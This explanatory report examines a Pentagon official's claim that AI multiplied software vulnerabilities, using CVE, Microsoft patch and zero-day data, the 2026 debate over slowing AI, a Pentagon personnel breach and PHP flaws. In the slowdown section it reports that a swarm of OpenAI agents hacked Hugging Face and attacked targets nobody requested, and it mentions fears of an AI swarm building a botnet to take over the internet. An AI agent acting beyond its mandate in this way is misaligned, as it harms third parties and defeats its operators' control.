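| Flaws unpatched on Pentagon systems | The Department's machines have ten times as many known holes | The Department |

AI can multiply the number of flaws found in software without adding any. For example, human testers might find ten flaws a year in a program that has 1,000. If an AI model finds 100 in a year, discoveries have risen tenfold, but the program is no worse than it was, and it will be better once its maker repairs those 100.

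AI probably also adds some flaws, because it has brought a lot of new software into use. The security company VulnCheck found that 28 of the flaws attackers newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in AI products (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). But nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered, so nobody can say whether the total is rising or falling.

### Flaws discovered

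The broadest public record of discovered vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, in which software makers and security organizations give each publicly reported flaw its own number. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 28,312 entries in 2023, 39,718 in 2024 (up 40 percent) and 47,801 in 2025 (up 20 percent). The catalogue gained 106,057 entries in the first eleven months of 2026, 2.5 times as many as in the same months of 2025.

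Most of the increase came after the spring. In August, the last full month before Stanton spoke, there were 12,252 new entries, 3.5 times as many as a year earlier. The 17,223 entries in November were 5.7 times as many as a year earlier, though November 2025 had the fewest of any month that year. The August figure is a tenfold increase only when compared with August 2020, and the monthly number had already tripled between then and August 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

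These are dates of publication, which may come long after somebody found the flaw. Poleg also warns in *Software vulnerabilities published per month* that the count measures reporting activity, not how insecure software is. For example, the developers of Linux began assigning their own CVE numbers in February 2024 and gave them to thousands of fixes they had copied into older versions. This accounts for some of the growth in 2024.

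Something similar happened from January to April 2026, when publications ran far above forecast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributed nearly all of the excess to two organizations that had greatly expanded their reporting, presumably VulnCheck and GitHub, where many programmers share their code. SecurityBrief US (2026) reports that GitHub's security notices rose 449 percent in a year and that the number of CVEs VulnCheck assigned rose 3,119 percent. VulnCheck's increase was about 32-fold, far more than Stanton's factor of ten, but it was numbering flaws that had previously gone without a number. The forecasters also named AI-assisted discovery as a cause, and did not think software had become broadly worse.

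In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a nonprofit group, predicted 59,427 entries for 2026. It gave a 90 percent chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). If December is like November, the year will end with about 123,000 entries, above that range.

Microsoft's figures come closest to Stanton's. On 8 September, two days before the speech, the company issued fixes for at least 974 flaws (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*, 2026). In the fall of 2025, it averaged about 100 a month (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find so many.

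A month-by-month comparison in KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) covers flaws in Microsoft's own products and leaves out those of other companies that Microsoft also lists:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 116 | 457 | 3.9 times |
| September | 94 | 998 | 10.6 times |
| October | 180 | 1,475 | 8.2 times |
| November | 71 | 1,115 | 15.7 times |
| January to November | 1,178 | 5,552 | 4.7 times |

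Someone who read about Microsoft's release that week could easily have inferred a factor of ten. Nearly all of those flaws had been zero-days, in the broad sense of the term, until Microsoft fixed them. Stanton may have got his figure this way, but that is only a guess, since nobody seems to have linked it to Microsoft. He may instead have had an internal count, or meant "a changed order of magnitude" loosely.

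Other software makers also issued large batches of fixes. An update to Google's Chrome browser released on 3 November fixed 213 flaws. A week later, a new version of the open-source browser Firefox fixed almost 100, and Adobe patched at least 110 across its products. Krebs on Security does not give figures for a year earlier, so growth rates can't be calculated from these counts. Linux developers' thousand patches in a month are hard to compare with other counts because of the way the developers assign identification numbers to vulnerabilities.

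### What AI systems have reported

Anthropic said in May that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. By the time Garrity wrote, 126 of them, about half of one percent, had become published CVE entries, and attackers had used one.

A finding becomes a CVE entry only after someone reports it, usually to the software's maker, and someone assigns it a number, and publication often waits for a fix. The 99 percent of findings without an entry probably include some real flaws still going through this process and some false alarms or duplicates, but the published figures don't show how many belong to each group. Garrity complained that Anthropic's public ledger had never grown beyond its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed the company's own deadline for disclosure.

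Including other organizations' discoveries, Garrity found 1,061 published flaws credited to AI. The CVE catalogue gained about 10,700 more entries in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Even if all the credited flaws were published in that first half, they would explain only about a tenth of the increase. AI's true share may be much larger, because people often don't mention how they found a flaw. The biggest jump, including Microsoft's, came after June.

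### Flaws exploited before a fix

The number of zero-days in the narrow sense, meaning flaws that attackers used before a patch was publicly available, hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Google's researchers counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). The figure for 2026 will presumably come out next spring. A tenfold rise from 2025 would put it at about 900.

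VulnCheck's data give a rough idea of what to expect, and they show a slight fall in the number of flaws exploited on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 495 flaws newly known to have been exploited, 23.4 percent of them (about 116) that early. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 newly exploited flaws for the whole of 2025, 29 percent of them exploited that early, or about 128 per half-year. VulnCheck's test is looser than Google's, since a maker can issue a patch before the CVE entry appears.

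The US government's list of exploited flaws has grown slowly too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers are using it. It added 187 in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, according to Cyble, a security company. By 10 November 2026 it had added 217 more, about 3 percent faster than the 2025 pace. Microsoft marked 21 flaws in its products as exploited in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with 23 in the same months of 2025.

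Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reported a larger increase in newly exploited flaws, of up to 40 percent for the second quarter. Rapid7 sells tools for dealing with the problem, but even if its figure is right, the increase is far less than tenfold.

All of these counts omit undetected attacks, and foreign intelligence services try to avoid detection. Evidence of an attack often turns up months or years later, so the numbers for 2026 will rise, but they would have to rise enormously to support Stanton's figure in the narrow sense.

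The following table lists the yearly series. The growth column compares 2026 with the same part of 2025 where monthly figures exist, and otherwise compares the average pace in each year.

| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE entries | 28,312 | 39,718 | 47,801 | 106,057 (to November) | 2.5 times |
| Flaws in Microsoft's products | – | – | 1,178 (to November) | 5,552 (to November) | 4.7 times |
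| Zero-days used in attacks, Google's count | 100 | 78 | 90 | – | – |
| Additions to CISA's list | 187 | 185 | 245 | 217 (to 10 November) | 1.03 times |
| Newly exploited flaws, VulnCheck's count | – | – | 884 | 495 (to June) | 1.1 times |

Stanton's figure is therefore about right for one very large supplier in the month he spoke, but too high for the industry as a whole. If he meant flaws that attackers had exploited before a fix was available, the public evidence contradicts his figure.

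### Flaws on Pentagon systems

There seems to be no published count that could confirm or refute Raw Story's version of the claim, which was about the Pentagon's own networks. Any count would depend heavily on the method, because one missing patch on 10,000 computers could count as one vulnerability or as 10,000. CISA's list doesn't help, since its repair deadlines bind only civilian agencies.

The claim could still be true. Microsoft delivers each month's Windows fixes as a single package, so a computer either has all of them or none. A machine that missed a month of Microsoft's updates lacked about 100 fixes in the fall of 2025 and about 1,000 in the fall of 2026. Not every fix applies to every machine. In November, 726 of the 1,094 flaws were in Windows and 174 were in Office, according to *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026). But the number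 of known vulnerabilities in a neglected computer could still rise roughly tenfold in a year without its administrators becoming more neglectful.

A tenfold rise would be less alarming than it sounds. Most of the vulnerabilities already existed in 2025, and installing the latest package would close about a thousand of them as easily as it once closed a hundred.

### How much more work there would be

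Stanton's claims about zero-days and about chaining both affect the workload, and the effects multiply, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose a team receives 200 findings a month and has to fix only the 20 critical ones. If findings rise tenfold, it receives 2,000. If chaining also makes every flaw matter, it must fix all 2,000, a hundred times as many as before.

Half of that hundred, so to speak, comes from each claim: ten times as many findings, and ten times as large a share of them to fix. In general, if findings grow by a factor *g*, critical flaws make up a share *c* of the total, and a share *s* of the other flaws also needs fixing, the work grows by a factor of *g* × (*c* + *s*(1 − *c*)) ÷ *c*. Here *g* is 10, *c* is 0.1 and *s* is 1. Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

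| Findings a month | Flaws the team must fix | Number of fixes | Compared with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | All | 2,000 | 100 times |
| 2,000 | Critical only | 200 | 10 times |
| 2,000 | Critical, plus a tenth of the rest | 380 | 19 times |
| 500 | All | 500 | 25 times |
| 500 | Critical, plus a tenth of the rest | 95 | about 5 times |
| 200 | All | 200 | 10 times |

The rows with 500 findings are based on the 2.5-fold growth of the CVE catalogue. In the last row, findings have not increased, but the team still has ten times as much work. Stanton's argument for maintenance therefore holds even if his figure is wrong, provided he is right about chaining.

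Not every minor flaw is likely to matter, and a sensible team would start with the ones that many possible attacks rely on. But identifying those flaws also takes time, and the team would have to do it again whenever the network changed.

Trend Micro (2026) reported that the share of flaws that are critical had roughly halved as the total grew. If it fell from 10 percent to 5 percent while findings rose tenfold, a team that fixed only critical flaws would have five times as many to fix. In Epoch AI's figures, however, the share of entries rated critical rose from 8 percent in 2025 to 11 percent in the first eleven months of 2026. The two counts may treat unrated flaws differently or cover different periods.

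The example also assumes that each fix takes the same effort. If Microsoft delivers 700 Windows fixes in one package, the team has one package to test and install. KBY Technologies argues that, for this reason, the monthly count is no longer a useful measure of risk for most organizations. The count matters more for products that administrators patch separately, such as Microsoft's email and database servers, because they have to decide which to patch first. The supply depot's ordering program also has to be patched separately. A larger Windows package may also be more likely to break something, which would slow testing.

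Teams can also reduce the work by concentrating on flaws that attackers are known to use. Chris Goettl, an executive at the software company Ivanti, recommended this in November, noting that CISA had added only 217 flaws to its list in a year with about 95,000 new CVE entries. Garrity's ratio of exploited flaws to published ones was 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the hypothetical team would have to fix 28 flaws out of 2,000. This is good advice for most companies, which can learn from attacks on others. It is riskier for the Pentagon, because a foreign state might save a new exploit for the US military, and the Department would then be the first victim.

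### Is the surge a backlog being cleared?

The hopeful interpretation is that AI is finding old flaws so that software makers can remove them. None of the flaws behind Microsoft's thousand fixes in November had been public before the release, and only a small group of people had known about most of them. If the supply of old flaws is limited, software could be much safer after a few bad years for administrators.

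The number of exploited flaws stayed flat, which fits this interpretation. If attackers had found most of the new flaws first, exploitation should have risen too. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3 percent, which is about the usual rate. Garrity concluded that giving defenders access to advanced models was more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

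AI can help even when attackers already know about a flaw. *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that a researcher found a flaw in the Outlook email program with the help of Claude. It was the only flaw in Microsoft's November release that attackers were already using, and Outlook's users had no patch for it before the discovery.

If the backlog were nearly clear, discoveries should start to fall. Monthly growth in new CVE entries slowed from 26 percent in August to 22 percent in September, 14 percent in October and 1 percent in November. But the first five days of December brought 3,291 entries, a faster daily pace than November's, though five days are too few to establish a trend. Better models may also find flaws that current ones miss, and developers keep writing code with new mistakes.

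Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them. In March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, three prominent security experts warned that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Until a program's maker fixes a reported flaw, somebody else with a similar model may find it too.

The larger problem for the Pentagon is that a vendor can clear its own backlog while its customers' backlogs grow. The number of patches waiting to be installed is roughly the number that arrive each month multiplied by the average wait in months. For example, using invented figures, if 40 patches arrive each month and each waits three months, 120 are outstanding at any time. If 400 arrive each month and the wait stays the same, 1,200 are outstanding. To keep the total at 120, the Pentagon would have to cut the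 wait to about nine days.

Dustin Childs of the security company TrendAI thinks attackers are already changing their methods. Childs wrote in a November blog post that fewer exploited zero-days did not mean less exploitation, because AI is better at working backward from a patch than at finding flaws in software whose source code is secret. If Childs is right, the flat zero-day counts are reassuring mainly for organizations that patch quickly. Garrity found that, among flaws that attackers did exploit, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An organization that took 90 days to install patches would have finished before most of those attacks in 2025, but not in the first half of 2026.

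The surge may bring no benefit to software that its maker no longer supports. New and old versions of a program often share code, so a flaw that AI finds in the new version may exist in the old one too. When the maker repairs only the new version, attackers can use the patch to learn where to look in the old one. Some companies also patch old versions, as Apple did when it extended one of its November fixes to iOS 18, an old version of its iPhone software. But administrators can't count on that, and Lee Neely of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advised organizations to set a date for replacing devices that cannot run the current version.

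Attackers also exploit old flaws. In 2026, CISA added two from 2010 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Both are in Internet Explorer, a browser that Microsoft has retired.

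## The argument over slowing AI, September 2026 onward

Better AI models helped produce the flood of patches in 2026, so slowing their improvement might seem to give the Pentagon time to catch up. People in Washington were already arguing about a slowdown when Stanton spoke, though mostly for other reasons.

### The calls to slow down

On 8 September, two days before Stanton's speech, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

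Coxon warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything", but his larger fear was that people would lose control of them. Raw Story quotes him saying that AI could "kill us all" within a decade. Skeptics suspect that AI companies encourage such warnings to make their products seem all-powerful, but Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

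On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason he gave was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because companies were using it to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

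Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but not to stop training models. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of the coordination might be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

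Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path" (ABC News, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, replied, "Dario is right." *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Musk added that he considered human-level AI a greater danger than nuclear weapons. The same article reported that OpenAI had just delayed the launch of Astra to strengthen its safeguards.

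### Trump's "hoax"

On 13 September, President Trump told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

The next day Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He said that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Another post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". A week later he dismissed the warnings again and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings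 and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

Trump's more serious argument was about China. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he regards leadership in AI as central to competition between the two countries and thinks light regulation will preserve the American lead. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him that people were too alarmed about AI.

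Trump was mocking the idea of machines taking over. Hackers using AI to break into badly maintained networks are a different danger, which his own officials had been taking seriously for months.

### Who was answering Stanton

Few people in this argument were responding to Stanton's speech. Coxon had posted before it. Amodei cited recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons, Altman and Musk were replying to Amodei, and Trump was replying to the three executives. The responses to Stanton came from the specialists the Washington Post interviewed, including Horowitz and Leiserson.

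Amodei and Coxon were mainly worried about AI systems acting against people's wishes, while Stanton was worried about enemies using AI. Retellings sometimes blurred this difference. i24NEWS, for example, followed its account of Stanton's warning by saying that executives and lawmakers had "expressed similar concerns". Stanton did not call for a slowdown in the speech, and wanted the military to automate more of its own defense.

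Patching helps against both dangers. A swarm of agents building a botnet would presumably start with the machines that are easiest to hijack, including unpatched ones. If the supply depot updates its server, the server becomes a harder target for both a foreign spy and a runaway AI agent.

On 9 September, a day before Stanton spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Rounds and Rosen had complained about the Pentagon's technical debt in March, also before Stanton's warning. Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation generally, and thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

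### What the administration had already done

According to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026), Trump issued an executive order on 2 June creating an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry. A clearinghouse collects information centrally and passes it on, which is useful when many companies are finding flaws at once. It can tell the depot about a flaw sooner, but the depot still has to install the patch.

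Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Washington Post conference that he was worried about companies releasing what he called "cyber weapons". Stassis gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Michael said the companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about how people could turn their models into weapons. He was asking for safeguards, which a company can add without slowing its research. Amodei agrees that safeguards matter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

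Michael's approach has considerable merit. The suspected Chinese campaign of 2025 relied on Anthropic's agent, so better safeguards on American models can hinder foreign attackers too. But they offer little protection when a model is open-weight. There was also some tension in the Department's position, since it wanted companies to restrict attackers' use of their models but objected when Anthropic restricted the military's use.

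*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that US government actions took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. ABC News mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's advanced models, which is presumably connected. In September, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. So he was willing to restrict particular models, although he rejected a general slowdown. A worldwide shutdown is a crude way to protect networks, because it takes the model away from defenders as well as attackers.

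### How a slowdown could help, and how speed could

For old networks, the best argument for a slowdown concerns how fast new work arrives. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens over a year to the depot's backlog of 1,200 patches.

| Patches arriving each month | Patches installed each month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 5,520 |
| 200 | 40 | 3,120 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,200 |
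| 40 | 90 | 600 |
| 400 | 500 | 0 |

If a slowdown cut the arrivals from 400 to 40, it would prevent a much larger backlog. But the original 1,200 patches would still be waiting unless the depot also worked faster, and if it could install 500 a month, it would not need the slowdown.

Even if every company stopped training models tomorrow, the rate of new patches would probably not fall that far, at least for a while. Existing models are still finding flaws, and software makers are still working through the ones already reported.

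A slowdown might do more by delaying new methods of attack. Each improvement in the models makes some difficult combinations of flaws easy to exploit, and defenders need time to learn which ones. Defenders gain most if they get a new model before attackers do, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. That requires a company to delay the public release, which is different from slowing the research. If a model is developed six months later but released to everyone at once, defenders have no head start.

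Trump did not apply his case for speed to the Pentagon's networks, but there is a strong argument for doing so. If the United States slows down and China does not, China may be the first to have a model that can find the flaws in American software, and it will not disclose them to DISA. American companies were able to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview only because one of them developed it first.

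The weakness of this argument is that the Pentagon's main difficulty has been installing patches. AI may well speed up testing, but somebody must still approve each change and switch off the server, so faster AI probably helps attackers before it helps an organization like this.

### Attackers who would not wait

A slowdown beginning in September would have come too late to prevent dangerous models from being built. Mythos Preview was already writing working exploits in the spring. In June Amodei wrote of the cyber risks that "Mythos-class models present", and expected biological risks to follow. The models of early 2026 are probably capable enough to break into a server that has gone unpatched for a year.

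Better-protected networks had more to gain from a slowdown, because only the newest models could take over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. A slowdown could have delayed that capability, and it might still delay successful attacks on the fully hardened targets that Astra failed to compromise in Irregular's tests. Slowing AI may therefore help the well-maintained parts of the Defense Department network more than the neglected machines Stanton complained about.

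Open-weight models would also keep improving unless their makers joined the slowdown. The AI Security Institute had estimated that they were only months behind the best models in hacking ability, while Amodei hoped that a slowdown would gain "an extra year or two". If the gap is still that short, anyone could download the equivalent of today's best models before the extra time ran out. Open-weight developers might progress more slowly without a leader to imitate, but the Pentagon could not count on that.

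China is the hardest part of slowing AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to threaten to use trade to slow China's progress so that both sides will agree to slow down.

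Anthropic's answer is to protect the lead in *compute*, the computing power needed to train and run AI. It argues that democracies have a substantial lead and should avoid helping China catch up. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, strict enforcement of export controls could give the United States 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, rather than 6 times. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent more American compute, Rhodium Group expects the ratio to fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030.

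A lead of that size could delay the training of a Chinese model as good as the best American ones. It would do much less to stop an attack once such a model existed, because the tests of Mythos Preview and Astra showed that such models are cheap to run. Even with a twelfth of America's compute, a government could make a great many attempts.

### Would the Pentagon use the time?

Amodei rejected the idea of a pause in 2023 because he saw no good answer to the question, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there is one now, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn how to make later models safer. The work he describes would take place at AI companies, whose employees cannot install updates on the depot's server.

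The Pentagon failed to deal with the backlog in the roughly three decades before AI made it more dangerous. If officials believed a slowdown had removed the danger, maintenance money might again go to something more urgent.

Still, an extra year or two would be useful now, because that is roughly the time left to adopt zero trust and move the combatant commands to DODNet. A slowdown would protect the networks during these changes if the Department met its deadlines, but it has often missed deadlines in the past.

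Horowitz and the other specialists could call for repairs without settling this argument, because installing patches helps whether or not AI development slows. Patches protect against Chinese hackers, criminals and runaway agents, and installing them doesn't require Trump to change his mind or China to keep a promise. The strongest objection is that repairs take too long. Experts cited by i24NEWS said the Pentagon's systems would take a long time to fix, and Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. Slow repairs are a reason to restrict attackers' access to the newest models while the work continues, rather than to postpone it.

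### Positions in December

Trump has softened a little, at least toward China. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington on 25 September, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Mills reports that the leaders agreed only to keep talking and to discuss how to notify each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* makes the result sound firmer. Such a channel could help if an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's military networks, since the government whose networks were breached might otherwise mistake it for a deliberate attack.

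Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This fits Stanton's insistence that operators understand their agents. But if officials counted every blocked connection as a military decision, automated defenses would become much slower.

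Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department made it harder for China to get computing power by closing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centers. Huang, who opposed tighter controls, resigned from Nvidia in November at the request of its board. Rhodium Group still expects a muddled policy between strict enforcement and trade. The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November amid growing public hostility to data centers, so the new Congress may be more willing to regulate AI.

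On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation based on his proposal. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, a "speed limit" on using AI to build AI, and the overall pace of development. OpenAI also still wants to pace development, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, try to negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks failed.

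Anthropic has begun to slow down voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. These waits apply to work inside AI companies, so they would not stop a company from releasing a model to the public. The training delay might postpone Anthropic's next model by about six weeks, less than half the time an organization with a 90-day patching cycle needs to install one update.

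## Two events that tested the warning, September to December 2026

Two weeks after Stanton's speech, the public learned that intruders had had access to Pentagon personnel files for about nine months. A month later, the developers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws.

### The breach at the Defense Manpower Data Center

The personnel files belonged to the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps more than 60 million records on troops, veterans, civilian staff, contractors and their families. *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the breach on 24 September, based on a letter the Department was sending to the people affected. Four days later a defense official said the files covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed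 sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026).

The files included names and Social Security numbers and, for some people, dates of birth, contact details and military occupations. A foreign intelligence service could use the occupations to decide whom to approach. The official blamed "a small number of unauthorized users" but did not identify them. The official also said there was no evidence yet that anyone had misused the data.

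*Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the intruders got in through a vulnerability in a file-sharing system. They had access from October 2025 until 16 July 2026, when the center discovered and repaired the flaw. The Department began mailing letters about two months later.

Officials have not said whether a patch for the flaw already existed. If the maker had issued one in 2025 and nobody had installed it, the breach would be a clear case of the neglect Stanton described. If nobody knew about the flaw, prompt patching could not have prevented the first break-in. The cause may instead have been a badly chosen setting. The center's quick repair suggests that a remedy was readily available by July, but it does not show how long the remedy had been available.

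The Department is easier to criticize for leaving the files unencrypted. Encryption is a basic precaution for Social Security numbers, and it doesn't require anyone to know about a particular flaw. It might not have stopped these intruders, though, because a file-sharing system that decrypts files for its users can sometimes decrypt them for an intruder too.

### The Marines' lawsuit

On 20 October Tristyn Edwards, a serving Marine, and Morgan Stampfli, a former one, filed a class action against the Department in the federal court in Washington. They want to represent everyone whose information the intruders opened. Their main allegation is that the Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before the breach (Terrill, 2026).

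According to Richards (2026), in *A new class action claims a Department of War data breach*, the Marines rely partly on a Department rule that system owners must check their logs for suspicious activity at least weekly. The intruders had access for 37 to 41 weeks, depending on when in October they started. The Marines argue that nobody could have followed the rule for that long without noticing the intruders. This is plausible but not certain, because someone who downloads files through a flaw in a file-sharing system may look much like an ordinary user in the logs.

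The Marines also cite an inspector general's report from July, which they say found the Department's information security program ineffective for five years. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *The DoW’s FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) includes a caveat that its results do not fully represent the Department's overall rating. It came out on 16 July, the day the center discovered the breach, so the Department could not have ignored it beforehand. Earlier findings, including GAO's, would support the Marines' case better, but a general warning about weak security does not show that the Department knew of this flaw.

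The difference matters legally because, under the Privacy Act of 1974, the Marines can win damages only if they show that the Department acted intentionally or willfully and that they suffered actual losses. Edwards reports $317.91 in fraudulent debit card charges, nearly a month before his letter arrived on 18 September. Stampfli says that someone used his card details for a $271.19 order sent to a stranger in Illinois. Richards does not list payment card numbers among the exposed information, so whoever made these purchases probably got the numbers elsewhere.

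Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon Patched the Breach, Now Two Marines Want Answers* that the Pentagon did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit. In its letter to the people affected, the Department wrote that it had started its incident response immediately and was working to "assess and enhance" the system's security. It offered them a year of credit monitoring, which the Marines consider inadequate because identity theft can happen years later. Smith also wrote that the Pentagon repaired the flaw nine months after officials found it, but by the Department's account, the intruders had access for nine months and officials repaired the flaw the day they found it.

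No public evidence shows that AI played any part in the breach. The intruders got in about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but that date does not rule AI out, because hackers were already using less capable AI agents in 2025. Even without AI, an intruder would have plenty of time to exploit a weakness that lasts nine months. The breach is therefore evidence of neglect and slow detection. AI would make slow detection more dangerous, since the best models can now take over a simulated network in hours.

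### The PHP flaws

More than 70 percent of websites use PHP, by some estimates. Security researchers called the two flaws "PHP2Shell", after the *shell*, a program for typing commands to a computer. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use the flaws to run code on a web server without logging in.

Both flaws involve data left behind in the server's memory, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). PHP limits how much memory each visitor's request can use. In the first flaw, if a request reached that limit while PHP was preparing data, PHP could leave the data half-prepared and later treat it as valid. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory from a previous request, which a later request could then use. The first flaw was especially serious because, on one common type of server, it worked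 with the default settings and before any of the website's own code ran.

A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Each possible fix risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash, or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. Nobody knew of a practical attack, and the few developers who understood the code were busy. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for much of the language's development, called the delay "a structural failure". Most of these reasons for delay would probably be familiar to the supply depot's managers.

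Audits that used AI models ended the delay. The security company Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026, under an OpenAI program for repairing important software. On 11 August one of its researchers reported an attack that exploited the problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day. On 24 August another company, Wiz, reported a further method of attack. Three organizations had found the same mistake within two weeks, so an attacker with similar tools might have found it too.

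The fix took another 71 days, although it was the top priority of everyone working on security at the Foundation. Since July the security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and had published only 15 genuine flaws. AI helped sort the reports, but a person still made each decision and worked on every patch.

### The leak and the emergency patches

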